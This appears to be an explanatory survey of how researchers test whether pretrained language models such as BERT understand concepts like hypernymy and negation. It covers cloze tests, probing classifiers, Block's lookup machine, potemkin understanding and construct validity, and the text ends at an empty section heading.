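# Probing success and conceptual understanding in pretrained language models

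## Fill-in-the-blank tests, probing classifiers and two test concepts

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words, before any training for a particular task. Such models complete sentences very well. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) observe in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that it is still unclear whether they do so because they understand what the words mean. This question has become a central topic in computational linguistics.

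Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested BERT-large, the larger of two versions of a Google model, on two short sentences that illustrate the doubt. For "A robin is a ___", the five most probable words were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a ___", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

The first answer alone does not show that the model knows what a robin is, because a system that had merely recorded how often "robin" and "bird" occur near each other would give the same answer. The second sentence helps distinguish the two explanations, since someone who knows that robins are birds and understands "not" will not answer "bird", whereas a record of which words occur together would yield "bird" again. Some of the second list is correct, as a robin is not a penguin, a man or a fly, but its two most probable words make plainly false sentences.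 In the preprint of the same study, Ettinger (2019) called this unsurprising because people process language to work out meaning and judge truth, while a language model is trained only to predict, using whatever cues predict best.

### Masked models and next-word models

BERT is a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe how it learned. They took about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. They then picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict what had stood in those places. In four cases out of five a mask marker replaced the token. In the rest the network received a random token or the original one, because the mask marker would not appear in the tasks for which people later used the model. Nobody had to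 label anything: the text supplied its own answers. (BERT had a second training task as well, judging whether one sentence really followed another.)

A masked model can use the words on both sides of a gap. Next-word models, such as the GPT family, work from left to right, and each prediction can draw only on what came before. Such a model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given its predecessors:

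$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Much of the early evidence about concepts comes from BERT, while much of the recent evidence comes from next-word models, so the difference between these models matters when comparing early and recent results.

Both kinds produce probabilities for candidate words in the same way. At each position in the text the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers. A final layer turns that vector into one score *s* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

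$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

The experimenter takes the vector at the masked position in a masked model, and the vector just before the gap in a next-word model, which can't use any text after the gap. Ettinger therefore put every gap at the end of its sentence so that the same items would suit both kinds of model. BERT's one small advantage was a full stop after the gap, which made a single word more likely than the start of a phrase.

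Published tables often give logarithms instead of probabilities. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, report that for "A beagle is a type of ___" BERT-large gave "dog" a log probability of −0.1, "animal" −3.7 and "pigeon" −4.1. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are roughly 90%, 2.5% and 1.7%. With "not" inserted, "dog" still scored −0.2, or about 82%.

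### Cloze tests

A fill-in-the-blank test of this sort is called a cloze test. It began as a test for people, and Devlin and colleagues trace BERT's training task to Taylor's 1953 paper on it. In psycholinguistics, a word's cloze probability is the share of people who write that word in the gap. Ettinger compares model probabilities with these shares only loosely, because a share of respondents differs from a probability spread over a whole vocabulary.

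The method is attractive because it needs no further training. The model does what it was pretrained to do and the experimenter reads off the result, so the model cannot have learned a correct answer from the test's own examples.

Top-1 accuracy, also called "precision at 1", is the share of items on which the expected word is the model's most probable one. Top-5 accuracy, or "precision at 5", is the share on which it is among the five most probable. Both scores depend heavily on which words are candidates. An open candidate list includes every token in the vocabulary, while a closed list includes only a few words that the experimenter chose beforehand. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) used both in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. Their closed list had nine category words: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable.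 For "A robin is a ___", the top predictions were "robin", "bird" and "pigeon" with the open list, and "bird", "flower" and "tree" with the closed list. The table below keeps this order, but its probabilities and the two lowest places in the open list are invented.

| Word | Probability | Place in the open list | Place in the closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.40 | 1 | not a candidate |
| bird | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
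| pigeon | 0.05 | 3 | not a candidate |
| flower | 0.002 | 40 | 2 |
| tree | 0.001 | 70 | 3 |

If the expected word is "bird", the same probabilities count as a failure by open top-1 accuracy but a success by open top-5 and closed top-1 accuracy. Small differences in set-up can also change the result. "Bird" ranked above "robin" in Ettinger's run but below it in Ravichander and colleagues' run, so the same sentence is a top-1 success in one study and a failure in the other.

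Both kinds of list have drawbacks. With an open list, a model can be marked wrong for true answers that the experimenter did not have in mind, such as "A robin is a robin." A closed list avoids this problem but makes the task much easier, because random guessing among nine categories is right one time in nine, and the list may leave out the hardest competitors.

Closed lists also make it practical to test the many words and names that consist of several tokens and so cannot fill a single masked position. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) write out one full sentence for each candidate and compare the log probabilities of the sentences. In their example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of the versions with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). For a next-word model, the sentence score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. A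 masked model has no such sum, so Wiland and colleagues approximate one by masking the tokens in turn.

### Probing classifiers

The other main method uses the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probing classifier, on these vectors to see whether it can predict some property from them. Belinkov (2021) describes the setup in *Probing Classifiers*. The language model turns a text *x* into a vector *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* at some layer *l*. The researcher takes texts with known labels *z*, such as the part of speech of each word, and trains a separate model *g* to predict *z* from *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. The researcher then scores *g* on labelled examples. Training *g* does not change the language model.

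In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, for example, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", ran these through three next-word models, and averaged the vectors at every layer. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the relation, with no word appearing in both the training and test pairs. For pairs whose second word was more general, such as "dog" and "animal", accuracy at the best layer was 56% for GPT-2 and 75% for the much larger Llama 3.1. Guessing among the five labels would give 20%.

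Researchers have usually taken a good score to mean that the information is present in the vectors, and a poor one to mean that it is absent or not in usable form. Belinkov's review treats both interpretations with caution. One reason is that the classifier does its own learning, and the language model may not use what the classifier finds.

### Why hypernymy and negation

The robin sentences combine two concepts, the first of which is category membership, or hypernymy. The general term is the hypernym and the specific term is the hyponym, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin", and "robin" is a hyponym of "bird". Cao and colleagues spell out the logic of this relation. It is transitive, so if "dog" is a hypernym of "beagle" and "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", then "animal" is a hypernym of "beagle". It is also asymmetric, since every beagle is a dog but not every dog is a beagle. Association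 need not be transitive or asymmetric. For example, "robin" is associated with "nest" and "nest" with "wasp", but it doesn't follow that "robin" is associated with "wasp".

Negation, the second concept, makes a true statement false and a false one true. English has many ways to negate a statement. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build their test questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The recent models they tested still have trouble with negation. When a question they had answered correctly was negated, they repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases.

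Both concepts apply to almost any subject. There are kinds of hammer and kinds of fish, and nearly every statement has a negation. A tester can therefore keep the concept fixed and change the topic, which helps to distinguish understanding of the concept from familiarity with one topic. For example, Kassner and Schütze produced 42,867 negated sentences on many topics by inserting negations into an existing test.

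Questions about both concepts also have right answers that do not depend on taste. WordNet lists the hypernyms of a word, and "not" reverses the truth of a sentence whatever the sentence is about. But a word has several correct hypernyms at different levels, and "A robin is not a ___" has thousands of true completions, so it makes little sense to expect one particular word there. For negated sentences, Ettinger therefore compares two fixed candidates, such as "bird" and "tree", and checks whether the one that makes the sentence true has the higher probability, instead of counting correct predictions.

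The two concepts also complement each other. In a plain category sentence, the true word is usually the associated word too, so success is hard to interpret. Negating the sentence makes that associated word false. A model that relies only on association should therefore do well on plain category sentences and badly on negated ones, and BERT's answers about the robin fit that pattern.

### Models as tools and models as agents

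Ravichander and colleagues distinguish two perspectives in research that gives models cloze sentences. Researchers who take the "instrumentative" perspective see a model as a tool for storing and retrieving facts, and aren't asking whether it understands anything. Those who take the "agentive" perspective treat it as an agent and ask what competences it has.

The best-known early fill-in-the-blank test is LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to see whether a language model could stand in for a database. They turned facts made up of a subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), into cloze sentences with the object missing. They defined a model as "knowing" a fact if it fills the gap correctly. On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, an online database, BERT-large had a top-1 accuracy of 32.3%. A conventional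 system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. The right word was among BERT's ten most probable in around 60% of cases.

These are useful numbers for a tool, and the tool perspective also explains how Petroni and colleagues dealt with failures. They wrote one sentence pattern for each relation by hand, found that other wordings sometimes worked better or worse, and concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. In their example "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the correct answer in LAMA is "dog". BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, with a probability of about 74%, then "breeds", and "dog" third, at about 9%. Top-1 accuracy counts this as a miss, but "dogs" would still tell someone what a bulldog is. Petroni and colleagues claimed only that BERT can retrieve facts. They warned that it might not "understand" the sentences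 in its training data and could have learned its answers from words that occur together.

LAMA is now of historical interest. It accepts only single-token answers, and next-word models can be tested only on items whose blank comes last, as *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains. Wiland and colleagues also list faults in the data. "Germany shares a border with ___" has "Poland" as its only accepted answer, and "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of the items about which continent a place is in. Later tests of factual recall often use direct questions instead, partly because fill-in-the-blank items can underestimate what next-word models can recall, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes.

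On the agent perspective, the same cloze answers have to support a much stronger claim. If one wording fails and another works, the user of a tool can keep the one that works, but someone who credits the model with the concept of a bird has to explain the failure, because a person with that concept could apply it under either wording. Ravichander and colleagues therefore require an agent, but not a tool, to use knowledge generally and consistently. The question of understanding arises only for an agent, not for a tool such as a database that correctly returns "bird" for "robin".

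## What understanding a concept could mean, and when a test can show it

Anyone who credits a model with the concept of a bird because of its answers is relying on an argument with two premises:

1. The model passes test *T*.
2. Only something that understands concept *C* would pass *T*.
3. So the model understands *C*.

Premise 1 is usually easy to check because anyone can rerun the test, though researchers may disagree about whether ranking "robin" just above "bird" counts as a pass. The main dispute is over premise 2, which is a claim about every other system that might take the test. Premise 2 is false when the test is the single sentence "A robin is a ___", because a system can pass by word association alone.

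The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour, however hard, can make premise 2 strictly true.

### Block's machine

Block argued against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagined programmers writing down every conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and an hour allows only so much typing. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on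 until the hour is up.

The machine would talk sensibly about robins, penguins or anything else, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Block compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other, producing brilliant games that are no evidence of the player's own brilliance.

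Nobody could build such a list. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the view under attack is about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. A defender could add that an intelligent system must find its answers without searching through so many possibilities. But this makes intelligence depend on how the system produces its answers as well as what they are, which is what Block set out to show.

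Block does not require intelligent beings to process information as people do. In Block's view, Martians who behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms would still be intelligent. Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored replies, rules intelligence out. Block admits being unable to say what "richness" of processing intelligence needs, so the argument does not settle whether a language model's processing is rich enough.

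The objection about size does not apply to a test of one concept. A stored list of about 34,000 answers would get full marks on LAMA, an early test of factual recall, and would fit on any phone. A language model differs from such a list because it assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has written before. But its training text may contain the questions and answers of a published test, a problem known as data contamination. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the test may then measure memory for the answers instead of the skill.

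Researchers can still defend a weaker version of premise 2, on which something without the concept would *probably* fail. How strongly a pass then supports understanding depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{understands } C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{does not understand } C)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system with the concept of a bird passes a set of plain category sentences 95% of the time, and a system that relies on word association passes 85% of the time. The ratio is about 1.1, so a pass is very weak evidence that a system has the concept. If negated sentences lower the second figure to 10% and leave the first unchanged, the ratio is 9.5 and a pass is much stronger evidence. The lower probability is hard to estimate because it covers every way of lacking the concept, and philosophers do not agree on what having one involves.

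### Four accounts of having the concept "bird"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes a long dispute over whether concepts are abilities, mental representations or abstract objects. On the abilities view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. One of these abilities can exist without the other, so it helps to treat them as separate accounts of having a concept.

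On the simplest account, a system has the concept "bird" if it sorts birds from everything else. The evidence would be correct answers about many cases, especially unfamiliar and atypical ones such as penguins and bats. A text-only model can sort words and descriptions but not animals, and "A robin is a ___" is a small test of that sorting.

The standard objection to treating reliable responses as understanding comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Wanderer's *Parrots* quotes him asking how a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" when it sees red things differs from a person who makes the same noise. A thermostat likewise responds reliably to cold. Brandom holds that neither the parrot nor the thermostat understands its response, although the response can mean something to us.

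**Inference.** According to Brandom, a parrot that says "that's red" doesn't grasp what follows from it, for instance that the thing has a colour. Someone with the concept "bird" should be able to conclude from "a robin is a bird" that a robin is an animal and is not a fish. A tester could invent a word, give the model the sentence "a dax is a bird", and check what it infers about daxes. The model could not rely on a learned association between "dax" and "animal", because the word is new to it.

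This account has difficulty specifying which inferences a concept requires. A child who believes that all birds fly will wrongly infer that penguins fly, but few people would say that the child has no concept of a bird. The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the whole approach. McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession* reports his view that having the concept of a table is simply being able to think about tables "as such". This avoids having to pick out the essential inferences, but it leaves open how a tester could tell from outside that a system is thinking about birds as birds.

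**Combination.** Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement in 1982, the generality constraint. If someone can think that *a* is *F*, they must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, *c* is *F* and so on. A person who can think that a robin is a bird can therefore think that a robin is a vehicle, or that a trout is a bird. Both thoughts are false, but the person understands them. (Philosophers also call much the same idea systematicity.) A model would give evidence of meeting the constraint by answering sensibly when "bird" appears in combinations that are rare in ordinary text.

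Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that the requirement can be made stricter or looser by varying what counts as being able to have a thought, what it takes to entertain one, and how many of the possible combinations a thinker has to manage. Evans seems to have excluded category mistakes such as "Caesar is prime", and he conceded that the constraint is "an ideal" which human thought meets only approximately. Clapp and Duhau conclude that a reading that is strict in all three ways is implausible, perhaps even incoherent, while one that is loose in all three is nearly trivial. A researcher who judges that a model fails because it combines "bird" badly therefore has to state the standard and check that people meet it.

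Understanding a concept could mean having a mental representation of it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now standardly take concepts to be mental representations, physical items that carry meaning and cause one another in a chain of thought. On this view, a system with the concept "bird" would have an internal state that stands for birds and plays a part whenever the system deals with them. Answers alone could not establish this. A probing classifier that can read "bird" off the model's vectors is a start, but a researcher would still have to find the state, change or remove it, and see whether the answers about birds changed accordingly.

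This account has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer that we might reasonably describe as thinking it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program represents that thought. If Dennett is right, failing to find a "bird" state in a model would not prove that the model lacks the concept. Defenders of representations reply that abilities themselves need explaining, and that abilities alone cannot explain how people can have an unlimited number of thoughts.

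On one view, concepts are abstract objects, namely the meanings of words, and to understand "bird" is to "grasp" its meaning. Critics object that grasping is only a metaphor until someone explains it. A tester would have to explain it using one of the other accounts, so this view adds no test of its own.

Block's machine has the concept "bird" on some of these accounts but not on others. In an hour's conversation it would sort birds correctly, draw the right inferences and combine "bird" with any other word the judge used. If doing these things were enough to have the concept, the machine would have it. Block's view that it understands nothing also depends on how the machine works. Yet teachers judge their pupils' understanding from a few written answers alone, and mostly succeed.

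### Keystone sets and potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this success to the narrow range of mistakes that people make. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. An exam can be short because examiners know roughly which misunderstandings to look for.

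The formal version starts from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations people might have, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ contains all those language models might have.

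A *keystone set* $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

No person who misunderstands the concept would get every string in a keystone set right. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on every string in a keystone set but differs from it on other strings. Each string that the model gets wrong is a *potemkin*, named after the sham Potemkin villages.

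This invented example uses four statements about birds. The human set contains three interpretations: the correct one, that of a person who thinks only flying animals with feathers are birds, and that of a person who thinks every animal with wings is a bird. The last column shows a model's interpretation.

| Statement | Correct | "Feathered and flies" | "Has wings" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
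| A robin is a bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A penguin is a bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A bat is a bird | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A robin is not a bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The statements about the penguin and the bat form a keystone set. Only the correct human interpretation gets both right, and both are needed because the "has wings" interpretation is right about the penguin and the "feathered and flies" interpretation is right about the bat. The model also gets both right, but it accepts "A robin is not a bird", which none of the three people would, so that statement is a potemkin.

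Adding the negated statement to the test would reveal this model's misunderstanding but might miss another model's. Four yes-or-no questions allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 interpretations. Four of these pass the keystone, but only one is correct. If a model could have any of the 16, the test would need all four questions, and if there were four thousand questions, it would need all of them. A short test works only if something limits the possible misunderstandings. We know from experience which misunderstandings to expect in people, but nobody has a comparable list for language models.

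Mancoridis and colleagues therefore conclude that a test built for people is valid for language models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. It would be enough for every model interpretation to be one that a person might also have. Premise 2 can thus be true of people and false of models for the same test, so passing a school exam may show more about a pupil than about a model.

In their framework, Mancoridis and colleagues implicitly choose one account of concepts. An interpretation is a rule for sorting strings, so understanding a concept means sorting every relevant string correctly, by whatever means. A list machine with a complete list would qualify. The standard is also strict, because a single wrong answer in $\mathcal{X}$ makes $f \neq f^*$. Few people could meet it for "bird" if the strings included descriptions of fossils that zoologists disagree about.

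### How often models misapply concepts they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins in seven models: Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They chose 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques such as the haiku, nine concepts from game theory and eleven psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can define a haiku properly can also recognise and write one.

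Each model first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote an instance under extra constraints, such as a set theme or a word to include. In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the share of answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. Across all models, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

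These three figures are on different scales. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% errors, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 means "no better than guessing". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means 40% errors. The models made the fewest errors in classification, even though its published rate is the highest.

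A model might misapply a concept because it has a slightly wrong but stable idea of it, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce instances and non-instances of concepts and then, in a fresh query, judge whether each was an instance. On the same doubled scale, incoherence was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude-3.5, so their judgments contradicted their earlier answers in nearly a third of cases. It was only 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini, which both work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied concepts about as often as the others, which suggests that its mistakes were mostly stable.

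An automated check gave higher figures. Models that had correctly answered a question from a general knowledge exam then wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded versions of the answers in which they had deliberately put a subtle error. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, a scaled rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, since it leaves out mistakes that a model makes in both answering and grading. But a model may miss a subtle error through carelessness as easily as through misunderstanding the concept, so the figure may also be too high.

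#### Objections to the experiment

A single definition may be too easy a keystone. Teachers do not assume that a pupil who can recite the quadratic formula understands it, and usually want to see the pupil use it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues answered this objection with a simulation that added several correct classifications to the keystone. Models that passed the longer keystone did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is a good answer for classification, because a person who had defined a concept and used it correctly several times would normally keep using it correctly.

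Mancoridis and colleagues have a weaker answer to the objection that people also misapply concepts they can define. One of the game-theory tasks was to construct a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off) and no repeated payoffs. Many students who can define Pareto optimality would make mistakes on this task. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they judge a person who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that do not rhyme, and then recognises that they do not. These hand-picked examples are striking, but they do not show how often people would fail the same tasks. If people who give a correct definition also got, say, 20% of the tasks wrong, a definition would not be a keystone even for people,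 and many of the models' errors would not be potemkins in the defined sense.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The examples of psychological biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority whether each writer showed a given bias. People can reasonably disagree about whether an anxious post shows "catastrophizing", and classification errors were highest in this domain, averaging about 35% across the models. The average was about 21% in game theory, where economics students wrote the examples and the answers can be proved. Disputed labels may therefore have inflated the overall error rate, but they do not explain all of it. The models also failed about 70% of the generation tasks in game theory, which a program marked. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of theirs, though each had at most nine.

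The experiment provides good evidence that, in these models, defining a concept correctly was a poor predictor of using it correctly. It is less certain that the models made kinds of mistakes that people never make, because showing this would require testing people on the same tasks. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The point about keystones does not depend on the rates, because a newer model that makes fewer errors could still make errors that no exam for people was written to find.

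### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such a hidden ability or trait a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Premise 2 is in effect a claim that a test has high construct validity for understanding a concept.

Most tests of language models come with little evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are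 approximate, because the reviewers used judgement to apply the categories and their agreement was only moderate on a sample that two people reviewed.

Bean and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark define the phenomenon first and then measure only that. When BERT lost a mark on LAMA for answering "dogs" instead of "dog", the test was measuring grammatical number as well as knowledge of categories. The constraints in the game-theory tasks may cause the same problem, because a model can understand Pareto optimality and still fail to keep all the payoffs different. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such side skills separately, so that researchers can tell which of them caused a failure.

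They also want the questions to represent the whole range of the phenomenon, which exams for people do poorly. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. Exams also seldom ask the same question in several wordings, since a person who can answer one can usually answer the others. Language models are sensitive to small changes of wording, so a test for them should include such changes. As in the keystone argument, the test should cover the mistakes that models make as well as those that people make.

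Even tests with the same name may measure different things. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examined tests of coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up before he went to school". The tests used competing definitions of coreference and ranked models in different orders, so a model's rank on one test was weak evidence that it could resolve coreference in general.

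#### Tying a test to a network of related measures

Comparing tests is central to Freiesleben's proposal, which begins from three accounts of construct validity. In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed an inferential account, in which validity depends on whether enough evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores. The oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955, defines an ability by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results.

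Freiesleben prefers the network. The causal account requires proof that abilities such as reasoning exist inside a model, and studies of models' internal workings have so far mostly explained narrower things, such as facts about Paris or addition. The inferential account doesn't require this proof, but it specifies little about what the ability is. A network gives the word "reasoning" a definite meaning without any claim about hidden causes. The causal account may be less demanding for a concept as narrow as "bird", though, because it is closer in scale to what those studies can already handle.

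The procedure has four steps, which Freiesleben illustrates with reasoning:

1. Researchers draw up the network before they write any questions. Theories of human intelligence connect reasoning with tasks such as continuing a number series, and predict that it rises with working memory but is independent of emotional intelligence.
2. They build a test for each task, and check that its questions are representative and that other tests of the same task give similar results.
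3. They combine the task scores into a score for each ability, and compare these across many models. Scores that should rise together must do so (*convergent* analysis), and scores that should be unrelated must be unrelated (*discriminant* analysis).
4. Where the results contradict the network, they revise either the tests or the network.

A network for category membership might predict that models which complete "A robin is a ___" correctly also accept that robins are animals, extend the properties of birds to a newly named bird, and reject "A robin is not a bird". If scores on the plain category sentences rose from model to model while the others stayed flat, the plain sentences would probably be measuring something else, such as word association. Language models suit this method well because one model can take far more tests than a human volunteer would. But larger models tend to do better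 at almost everything, so two scores may rise together only because of size. A fair comparison would need models of similar size or some other way to control for size.

Another difficulty is where to get the network. Freiesleben suggests starting with theories of human abilities, partly because readers will take words like "reasoning" in their human sense anyway. This assumes that abilities are related in models roughly as they are in people, which is close to the assumption Mancoridis and colleagues question. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may turn out differently, so a surprising result has at least two possible explanations. If a model does well on plain category sentences and badly on negated ones, the negated sentences may be a poor test of whether it understands "bird", or the two skills may not be related in a model as they are in a person. Freiesleben would usually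 suspect the test first, because methods for checking benchmarks are still immature.

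## Hypernymy in fill-in-the-blank tests

BERT does best on plain category sentences such as "A robin is a ___". Ettinger tested the model on 18 nouns from nine categories, using the word list from a 1983 study of how people's brains respond to true and false sentences. Ettinger changed only one word, replacing "bass", which has other meanings, with "salmon".

Both BERT-base and BERT-large ranked the correct category among the five most probable words for all 18 nouns. It came first for seven nouns in BERT-base (38.9%) and eight in BERT-large (44.4%). In the remaining cases, the model repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy".

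These repetitions are true, but the answer ranked after them can be false. BERT-large's list for the daisy sentence was "daisy", "rose", "flower", "berry", "tree", so its second answer was that a daisy is a rose. With only two candidates, such as "bird" and "tree" for "robin", both models gave the correct one the higher probability all 18 times.

Ettinger concluded that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms". But the test was so small that each noun counted for 5.6 percentage points, and it used familiar words such as "robin", "trout", "hammer" and "car".

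### From 18 nouns to 576

Ravichander and colleagues kept the nine categories and searched WordNet for more members. They accepted any noun that was not a name and had only one listed sense, which gave them 576. The single-sense rule avoids ambiguity, but it also favours unusual words such as "imaret", an inn for pilgrims in Turkey, because common words tend to have several senses.

With the whole vocabulary as candidates, BERT's top-1 accuracy fell from 38.89% on Ettinger's nouns to 23.09% on the larger set, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 100% to 48.96%. Ravichander and colleagues sorted 50 errors to see what had gone wrong:

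- 10% repeated the noun, as in "A yacht is a yacht".
- 14% named a correct category that was not one of the nine.
- 30% gave a very general word, often a part of speech, as in "An imaret is a noun".
- 12% gave a piece of the noun, as in "A penknife is a pen". Taking the last part of an English compound usually works (a steamboat is a boat), but here BERT took the first.
- 34% had no clear cause, although "horse" and "dog" came up several times.

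About a quarter of these "errors" are true sentences. If the sample is typical, BERT's first answer was true for roughly 42% of the nouns instead of 23%. Ravichander and colleagues therefore ranked only the nine category words in their other tests. With the choice limited to these words, BERT scored 100% on Ettinger's nouns and 67.53% on the larger set, where always giving the most common category would score 22.92%.

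### The same nouns in the plural

Someone who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds. Ravichander and colleagues used this to build a consistency test. They rewrote each sentence in the plural ("Robins are ___"), made the nine category words plural too, and gave credit for a noun only if BERT was right on both the singular and plural versions.

BERT scored 44.10% on the plural sentences and 36.63% on the pairs. Some errors involved very common words. BERT completed "A car is a ___" with "vehicle", but ranked "trees" above "vehicles" for the plural sentence. It also ranked "flowers" first for "robins". For "aircraft", its answer changed from "vehicle" in the singular to "fish" in the plural. An unfamiliar plural cannot explain that error, because "aircraft" is the same word in both forms.

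The percentages correspond to these numbers of nouns:

| | Plural right | Plural wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular right | 211 | 178 | 389 |
| Singular wrong | 43 | 144 | 187 |
| Total | 254 | 322 | 576 |

Only 211 of the 389 singular successes, or 54%, survived the change to the plural. If success in one form had nothing to do with success in the other, the share of nouns right in both would be

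$$0.6753 \times 0.4410 \approx 0.298,$$

or about 172 nouns. If BERT had a general ability that worked equally well in both forms, all 389 would have survived. The actual figure of 211 is above what independence predicts but far below what a general ability would give.

Even the excess over 172 may overstate what the two forms share, because a preference for certain categories can produce overlap without any knowledge of particular nouns. A system that always gave the most common category would get the same 132 nouns right in both forms, but if success in one form were independent of success in the other, the expected overlap would be only about 30.

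### The category word in a longer sentence

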